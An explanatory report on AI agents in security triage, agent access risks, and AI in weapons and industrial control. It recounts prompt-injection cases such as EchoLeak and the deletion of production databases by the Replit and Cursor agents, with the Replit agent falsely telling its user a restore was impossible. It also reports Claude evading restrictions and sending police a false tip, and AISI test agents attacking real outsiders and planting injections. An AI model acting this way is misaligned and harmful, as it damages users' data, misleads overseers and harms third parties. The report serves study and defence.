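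The harm from a wrong containment depends on the machine. Disconnecting a laptop may interrupt its user's work for an afternoon. If an agent disconnects the server that delivers a hospital's test results, doctors have to wait for blood results or get them by phone. A factory that loses a control server may have to stop production. If the system with 19 real and 499 false escalations disconnected a machine for every escalation, it would disconnect about 26 healthy machines for each compromised one. The policy would be worthwhile only if stopping an attack prevented more than 26 times the harm caused by a wrong disconnection, which may well be true for laptops but is unlikely for hospital servers.

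Vendors already sell automatic containment. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Unlocking an account is usually easier than restarting a production line, so this use is closer to the Australian advice to let AI act alone only when the action is narrow and reversible. A buyer would still need to know how often the agent locks out people who have done nothing wrong. Research often omits this too. For example, *PocketAgents* (2026), a study of agents that block attacks, states that its results do not estimate over-blocking in ordinary operations.

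### How well people do the same work

Human analysts miss attacks too, but measurements are rare. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a working European centre six cases from the centre's own records, with their usual tools, half an hour and no AI. The analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly. Two of the six were real threats, which 9 and 10 of the 12 analysts recognised, so together they failed to recognise a real threat in 5 of 24 judgements, or 21%. (One of the five was a blank answer.)

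That is better than the five ordinary designs in ALERT-BENCH and much worse than AIDA. But the cases differed, and 24 judgements at one centre are too few for a firm comparison. Working conditions may also be harder than the experiment, where a third of the cases were real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites research in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer.

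Some of the human errors resemble the agents' errors. Analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the centre's list of machines. Their verdict and explanation were both correct in only 31% of cases. One analyst's explanation was "action was prevented, it is OK". An institution that rejects AI triage because the AI cannot explain its verdicts should check whether its staff can explain their own.

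Begimher and colleagues report that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real incidents and reject 70% to 80% of false ones. If so, their agent is better than analysts at catching real incidents and about equal at rejecting false ones. They attribute the analysts' figures to operational data but do not explain how they obtained them. An operations centre learns that it missed an attack only if the attack is discovered later, so such data may well make analysts look better than they are.

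Having a person review every AI verdict reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a simulation in which the combined system catches 97.1% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 12.6%, when analysts review few of the alerts. When analysts review all of them, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but detection also falls, to 88.5%. This is because the simulation assumes that an analyst recognises 90% of real attacks, and so wrongly dismisses a tenth of those the machine caught. The exact percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, but any reviewer who can overrule a correct alarm will sometimes do so.

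### Whether people are fast enough

Speed is the usual argument for letting AI respond by itself. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to another group, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Google Cloud (2026), which sells AI for security, concludes that this makes triage at human speed obsolete.

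The 22 seconds do not quite support that conclusion. The hand-off is so fast partly because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. The second group still needs time to do its damage. Other intruders are in no hurry. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that in 2025 intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Against these slower intruders, noticing the break-in at all matters more than responding within seconds.

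Slow responses by defenders are a better reason to delegate security work to AI than fast attacks are. At Capita, a British outsourcing company, a high-priority alert went off within ten minutes of a break-in. According to the British data regulator, the ICO (2025), the company took 58 hours to respond properly, against a target of one hour. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and the regulator fined Capita £14 million. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the security team often had one analyst per shift, and the regulator thought isolating the device within four hours would probably have prevented the later damage. Even a mediocre AI agent that disconnected the device in the first hour would have done better, and so would a second analyst.

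Reports from working systems in 2026 are favourable but mostly concern speed and labour. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents in a telecom operator's core network cut the average times to detect and respond to threats by 40% and reduced human work twelvefold. These are the implementers' own figures.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the agents ran on OpenAI models that OpenAI was evaluating at the time. In a later timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 attacker actions inside its systems over roughly two and a half days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an LLM that sorts the company's security data helped flag the intrusion. The company then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the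 usual days. It had to run them on a model of its own choosing because commercial models refused to process the attack commands.

This is evidence that AI helps defenders, particularly in working through thousands of log entries. But the attacker moved through several groups of servers over a weekend before Hugging Face stopped it. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a human responder within minutes on any day.

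## How broad access lets attackers, or the agent itself, do damage

An agent that stops attacks from spreading needs permissions to disconnect machines and lock accounts. Anyone who takes control of the agent can use the same permissions to lock out the defenders.

Computer systems grant permission through *credentials*, such as a password or a *token* (a string of characters that a program sends with each request). The receiving system checks whether the token is valid and covers the requested action, but not whether the action makes sense. If a hospital gives an agent a token for looking up appointments, and the token also allows deletions, the agent can delete appointments even though none of its tasks require it.

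*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set it out as a design principle in 1975, and institutions have broken it ever since, mostly for convenience. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in May 2026, gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings instead of only its user's. It is harder to limit an agent's access than an ordinary program's, because the owner gives the agent a goal and leaves it to find the steps. An agent with too little access keeps stopping to ask for more.

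An AI agent's access determines how much damage its worst failure can do. Suppose an email assistant has a one in 10,000 chance each day of deleting everything it can reach. If it can reach all 5,000 mailboxes in a hospital, one failure could delete everyone's email. If the hospital instead gave each user a separate assistant limited to that user's mailbox, no single failure could destroy more than one mailbox. Giving only one user such an assistant would also reduce the expected loss 5,000-fold. To get the same reduction by making the full-access assistant more reliable, the hospital would need a daily failure rate of one in 50 million, and by the 3/n rule it would take 150 million failure-free days to confirm that rate.

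### How an attacker uses an agent's authority

A language model receives one sequence of text containing its owner's instructions, the user's request and any email or log file it has to read. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to obey the owner and treat the email or file only as information. This training makes the model less likely to follow a command in an email but doesn't rule it out, so attackers can plant commands in text the model will read, which is called prompt injection.

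Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the databases ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. An LLM has no separate channel, because it has to interpret an email to summarise it, and it interprets its instructions by the same process.

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a firm's emails and files. An attacker with no access to those files could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, the instructions could make it use its own access to leak confidential material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed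 the flaw and reported that no customers were affected.

Security specialists use the term *confused deputy* for a trusted program that someone induces to misuse its authority. The programmer Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a case involving a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that held billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

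The six agencies describe a modern version, in which an organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts because, in the logs, it looks like a trusted agent's usual work.

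In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. An attacker can similarly tamper with the documents the model consults. For instance, if someone adds a false line to a company's handbook saying that an internet address belongs to the backup service, a triage agent could close every alert about that address. A filter that looks for hidden commands would miss the line because it doesn't contain any.

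The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories, each with a scenario.

| Category | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | The purchasing agent |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permission once, at start-up, and relies on the old answer | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling component, reaches customer accounts and moves on to billing and refunds |
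| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way its owner did not intend | A user outside the IT team asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents | Agents pass unclear tasks around until the system slows down, then accept each other's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which part caused the outcome | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and the logs are too fragmented to explain it |

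The agencies invented these scenarios and give no figures for how often such incidents happen. The categories also overlap. For example, the purchasing agent's excessive access is a privilege problem, but investigators would first encounter the misleading logs, which are an accountability problem.

### Why an attack success rate says little about a real attacker

In 2025 Anthropic tested prompt injection on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. According to *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* (2025), attacks succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases when the agent had no special defences. In one case, Claude followed instructions in an email to delete the user's messages for "mailbox hygiene", without asking the user first. Anthropic then had Claude request confirmation before high-risk actions and let users decide which websites it could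 visit.

These figures are too old to describe current products, but testers still report success rates like this one, and buyers can easily misread them. The rate is an average over attacks that the testers chose. If better defences reduced it to 1%, and every attempt independently had that chance, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one who sent 500 would have a 99% chance.

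The attempts are probably not independent, though. If the 1% comes from one attack in a hundred that works every time, an attacker who finds that attack needs to send only one email. Security agents are especially exposed because their job is to read what attackers leave behind. The OpenSec test included injections in its material for this reason.

Monitoring can lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, and defenders notice failed attempts and block the sender after three, the attacker's overall chance is about 3%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets and what the agent can access if one succeeds.

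### Two deleted databases

An agent with broad access can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's programming agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It could do this because Replit did not yet automatically separate live data from the copy used for development. The agent then told Lemkin that a restore was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

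A similar deletion at PocketOS, whose software handles bookings for car-rental firms, had wider consequences. The AI Incident Database, a public register, dates it to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the programming tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came across a mismatched credential during a routine task in a test environment and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The live database was gone nine seconds after Cursor sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

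Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete things. Crane complains that all Railway tokens carry full authority. Railway's Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed and that this one covered the whole account, although Railway's process had not made the choice between them obvious.

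The disagreement may partly be about what "narrower" means. Apart from a separate scheme for outside apps, the tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects they cover, whereas Crane wanted a token that allowed only certain actions. A token limited only by project would have had to cover the live project to manage the live service's web addresses, so it might still have allowed the deletion.

Cursor's standing rules prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is software that tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This "confession" attracted a lot of attention, but it is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates such an explanation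 the same way it generates any other text. Crane made the more useful point that a model may not follow written rules, so the hosting system has to enforce the limits.

The backups survived, but Crane did not know that for more than 30 hours. Railway kept its ordinary backups on the same volume as the data, so they appeared to have gone too, and PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payments, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data from its own systems, which include separate off-site backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. If a hospital lost access to its patients' records for 30 hours, patients could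 be harmed even if the records were later recovered.

The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. A person who deleted it through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. An institution that lets agents take only reversible actions therefore has to check that each action can be undone whichever route the agent uses to take it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface too.

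### Unintended actions during tests

Replit's and Cursor's agents damaged their own users' data. In several tests during 2026, agents acted against outsiders.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

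In one case, nothing blocked an AI agent from sending police a false tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen somebody who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had apparently not considered that submitting a form could mislead a murder investigation.

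The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on Wednesday of the following week and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

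Even the company that keeps the logs has difficulty finding these events afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were running in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August because the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

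The most elaborate misconduct occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

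In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a configuration the public cannot buy. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That error does not fully explain the behaviour, which also appeared in runs where the agent had what it needed.

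AISI (2026) concludes that the incident caused no real-world harm. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public, suspecting that a file was malicious, had opened it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on this kind of vigilance. It noticed the activity on the fourth day, when general security monitoring detected traffic through an anonymity network, and stopped every run within an hour.

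AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but follow-up research gives reason to doubt that better instructions would be an easy remedy. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

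According to AISI, stating outright that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

### Whether a person could have done the same damage

Many engineers see little in these cases that is specific to AI. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames such deletions on the tools rather than the agents. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database software, and so has an interest in that diagnosis. But people with nothing to sell make similar criticisms of the AISI test. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute ran such agents without restricting their network access. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific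 American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

People also delete databases by mistake. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was working late to fix a fault, confused two servers and began deleting the live database. The engineer stopped the command within seconds, but nearly all the data had already gone. Several backup methods were not working, and GitLab lost about six hours of changes.

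The engineers' argument is largely right for the two database deletions. Keeping live data separate, using a token that permits only certain actions, or delaying deletion would have protected the owners whichever model they used. These safeguards also work even when nobody knows how often the agent fails, which is especially valuable because reliability is so hard to measure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security practice, but add that controls designed for people do not always work well for agents.

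People leave most of their excess access unused. An employee who finds a colleague's token in an unrelated file will usually realise that it isn't theirs to use, and would be held accountable for using it. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. An institution's permissions may have caused no trouble for years only because its staff had no reason to test them.

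The agent took nine seconds, but the GitLab engineer's command was about as fast. The bigger difference is that an agent can take more steps before anybody looks. An employee who had to find a token, read the documentation and write the request would have had more time to reconsider, and colleagues would have had more chances to ask what the employee was doing.

An agent might obey an instruction it finds in a log file, which few employees would do. Scale matters more, because all copies of an agent share its weaknesses. Attackers also trick employees with false emails, but an email that fools one person may not fool another, and some employees warn their colleagues. With an agent, an attacker can test messages on a copy until one works, then send it to every organisation that uses the product.

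Tighter credentials would not have prevented the false police tip, because anyone with a browser can fill in that form. Mythos 5 also didn't need a stolen token to pressure the maintainer, because anyone can open an account on a public website. To protect outsiders, an institution also has to limit which internet addresses an agent can contact. AISI is building such limits into its cyber tests, and its staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A tool that summarises asylum interviews could work without internet access. A triage agent that looks up suspicious addresses in outside databases needs access only to those databases.

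## Warning systems, weapons and physical infrastructure

Limiting an agent's access helps less when its job requires dangerous actions. An air-defence system must be able to launch missiles, and the software that runs a chemical plant must be able to open valves. The people in charge may have only minutes or seconds to check the system's output, and they can't undo a missile strike on an aircraft.

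The events that matter are also rare. A triage agent at a large company may see real attacks every week, but no early-warning system has ever faced a real nuclear attack. Nobody can measure how often such a system would miss one, so engineers test it on simulated attacks. Nearly every serious alarm will be false. If a system raises one serious false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any given year is one in 1,000, then about 99.9% of its serious alarms will be false. An officer who dismisses them all will almost certainly be right for a whole career, which makes it hard to keep taking them seriously.

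### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely reported a large Soviet attack. According to a memorandum for President Carter, a spurious warning had entered the computers by accident. They then passed it on automatically, as designed, to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so the warnings people received in different places all came from one source. The National Security Archive has published the memorandum and, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, declassified records of this alarm and of others in 1980.

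The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without Carter. Meanwhile, officers checked the satellites and radars directly. After six minutes, the satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. The warning was convincing because the training exercise was designed to be realistic.

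On 3 June 1980, the main American warning centres again received reports of a large attack. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, also by the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces the false alarm to one faulty chip. NORAD's computers constantly sent out messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, to show that the lines were working. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Different command posts saw different numbers of missiles, and the satellites and radars showed none, so the duty officers concluded that the warning was false.

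Three days after the false alarm of 3 June 1980, the computers produced almost identical information, according to a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). This time officers did not call an emergency conference, but some bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading warnings. But he wrote in a memo quoted by Time that there was no chance anybody would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. A Senate report counted 147 alarms in the 18 months to June 1980 that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. Even if the officers handled every one correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 2% under the 3/n rule, so the record doesn't justify Brown's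 claim that there was no chance. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried about "complacency" in how people handled such alarms.

In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles, and the warnings reached Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov at a command centre near Moscow (UPI, 2019). Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars could not have contradicted the satellites until some minutes later, when the missiles would have come over the horizon. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. This case is less well documented than the American ones, since it rests largely on what Petrov and a former commander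 said in the 1990s and later. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

The American officers could check one system against another, and a short calculation shows how much that is worth. Suppose that satellites and radars each produce one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the alarms are independent, they overlap about once in

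525,600 / (10 + 10) ≈ 26,000 years

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. If a single AI model interpreted both sets of data, that protection could disappear. The model might treat a satellite alarm as a reason to read a faint radar echo as a missile, and the officers would see two confirmations of one mistake. AI could also help, for instance by noticing that an "attack" matches a stored exercise. That would be safest as a separate check, with the original sensor data still available to the officers.

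### Aircraft that Patriot batteries mistook for missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people acted on a mistake made by Patriot, an American air-defence system. Patriot's software tracks objects in the sky, classifies them by how they fly, and can recommend or carry out a launch. It used programmed criteria rather than a learned model.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered many missiles from around the world, rather than just those Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to include a descending jet. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably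 because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew took the silence as a sign of an enemy. They had about a minute to decide, believed the missile was coming at them, and had no direct link to their headquarters because some of their communications equipment had not arrived.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, describes how headquarters ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode. The system then fired without anyone at the battery deciding to fire.

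In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but in this war it faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended that operators be more involved. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one in 20,000 flights. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 simulated flights without a wrong launch to show that the rate was lower than that. The simulations would also have had to include failed radio equipment and missing headquarters links.

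Patriot also intercepted Iraqi missiles that could have killed many people, and no crew could have aimed at them by hand. Human judgement is not always better than an automated system. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

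### How armed forces use AI now

Official sources mostly describe AI as an aid to analysts and planners. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026, the terms for military use allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. An appeal court's order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), mentions "various military operations" without naming them.

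More is publicly known about systems that find targets in images. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg in 2024 that machine learning had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. People checked what the software found. Moore also said that, in tests, an AI tool that recommended the order of attack and which weapons to use had often done worse than people.

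Accounts differ on how the Israeli army uses AI in targeting. The army says its tools help analysts, who examine each target independently. In April 2024, intelligence officers anonymously told +972 Magazine that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person marked by a system called Lavender. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. If the officers' account is right, a person approved each strike but sometimes had too little time to find an error.

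General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders by processing information faster but must never make decisions for them. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over all actions critical to *informing* and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of either statement.

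The American–Chinese statement is narrower because it covers only the decision. A president could comply with it while relying on a warning that an AI had filtered and summarised. In the 1979 case, people also kept control of the decision, and the danger came from the information they were given. The 2022 wording does cover information, but it doesn't specify which steps count as critical. Neither commitment provides for inspections, and software would be very hard to inspect without revealing military secrets.

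### Language models in a simulated crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models might handle a nuclear confrontation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

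Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Attacks on the scale of all-out war were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, even when losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known end time. A tester who ran only open-ended games would have missed this aggression.

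However, the 95% figure does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. The models faced an invented crisis that was designed to be tense and included nuclear options, and they may have treated it as fiction. There were only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three that played. No government is known to be planning to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch.

The result matters more for advice, because an official could well ask a model to assess an opponent or list options, and a deadline could change what the model recommends. The possibility that the models recognised a game is little reassurance, because Mythos 5 often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated.

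### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the reliability of these models became part of a legal dispute. The American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had bought access to Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

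In February 2026, Anthropic said that leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Reliability was its main objection to these weapons, whereas it objected to surveillance mainly on civil rights grounds. Anthropic did not reject autonomous weapons in principle and accepted that they may prove critical for national defence. It said it had offered to work with the US defence department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not taken up the offer.

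The department held that a supplier should have no say in how the armed forces use a product within the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the final offer. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that the new contract wording "made virtually no progress" on either restriction.

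President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. According to the court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The limits on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically.

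On 25 September, a court of appeals in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges counted unreliability against Anthropic and warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. At the hearing in May, two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were sufficient reasons for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

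Anthropic worried that a weapon would attack the wrong people, while the majority worried that a system would refuse to work when soldiers depended on it. Both can happen. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and the government's lawyers cited this repeatedly. But the agency was not using the version made for national security work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Neither ruling establishes how reliably Claude could select targets, and the public still has no measured rate for either kind of failure.

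On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The US Department of Defense can choose its suppliers, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that its AI contracts must permit any lawful use. The department itself must then judge whether the AI is reliable enough. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not prohibit weapons that select their own targets.

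### AI in power stations, waterworks and factories

*Operational technology* means computers that control physical processes such as power, water and transport. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance groups uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery.

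| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Supplying data to train models and spot deviations |
| 1 | Controllers for one process | Small models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a safe state |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Models that look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators |
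| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | LLMs and agents that improve business processes; detection of cyber attacks |

Models that predict a number or category from sensor data typically work at levels 0 to 3. LLMs usually work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Diablo Canyon's document search, for example, is far from the reactor controls.

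The agencies say LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because these models can invent plausible information. *Safety* here means physical safety, such as keeping a boiler from exploding. The agencies also doubt that AI in general is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and they note that it may be too slow for processes with strict timing.

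Simpler models can fail too, often because the plant changes. A model trained on the vibrations of a healthy pump may be wrong about the same pump after the plant starts pumping a thicker liquid, a problem called *drift*. The agencies recommend setting limits for safe behaviour in advance, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and revalidating it regularly.

False alarms in a plant can be dangerous because they may lead operators to shut down equipment unnecessarily, and they distract people watching for real faults. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. By the same calculation, most escalated security alerts are false. The agencies also warn that operators may lose the skill to run equipment manually.

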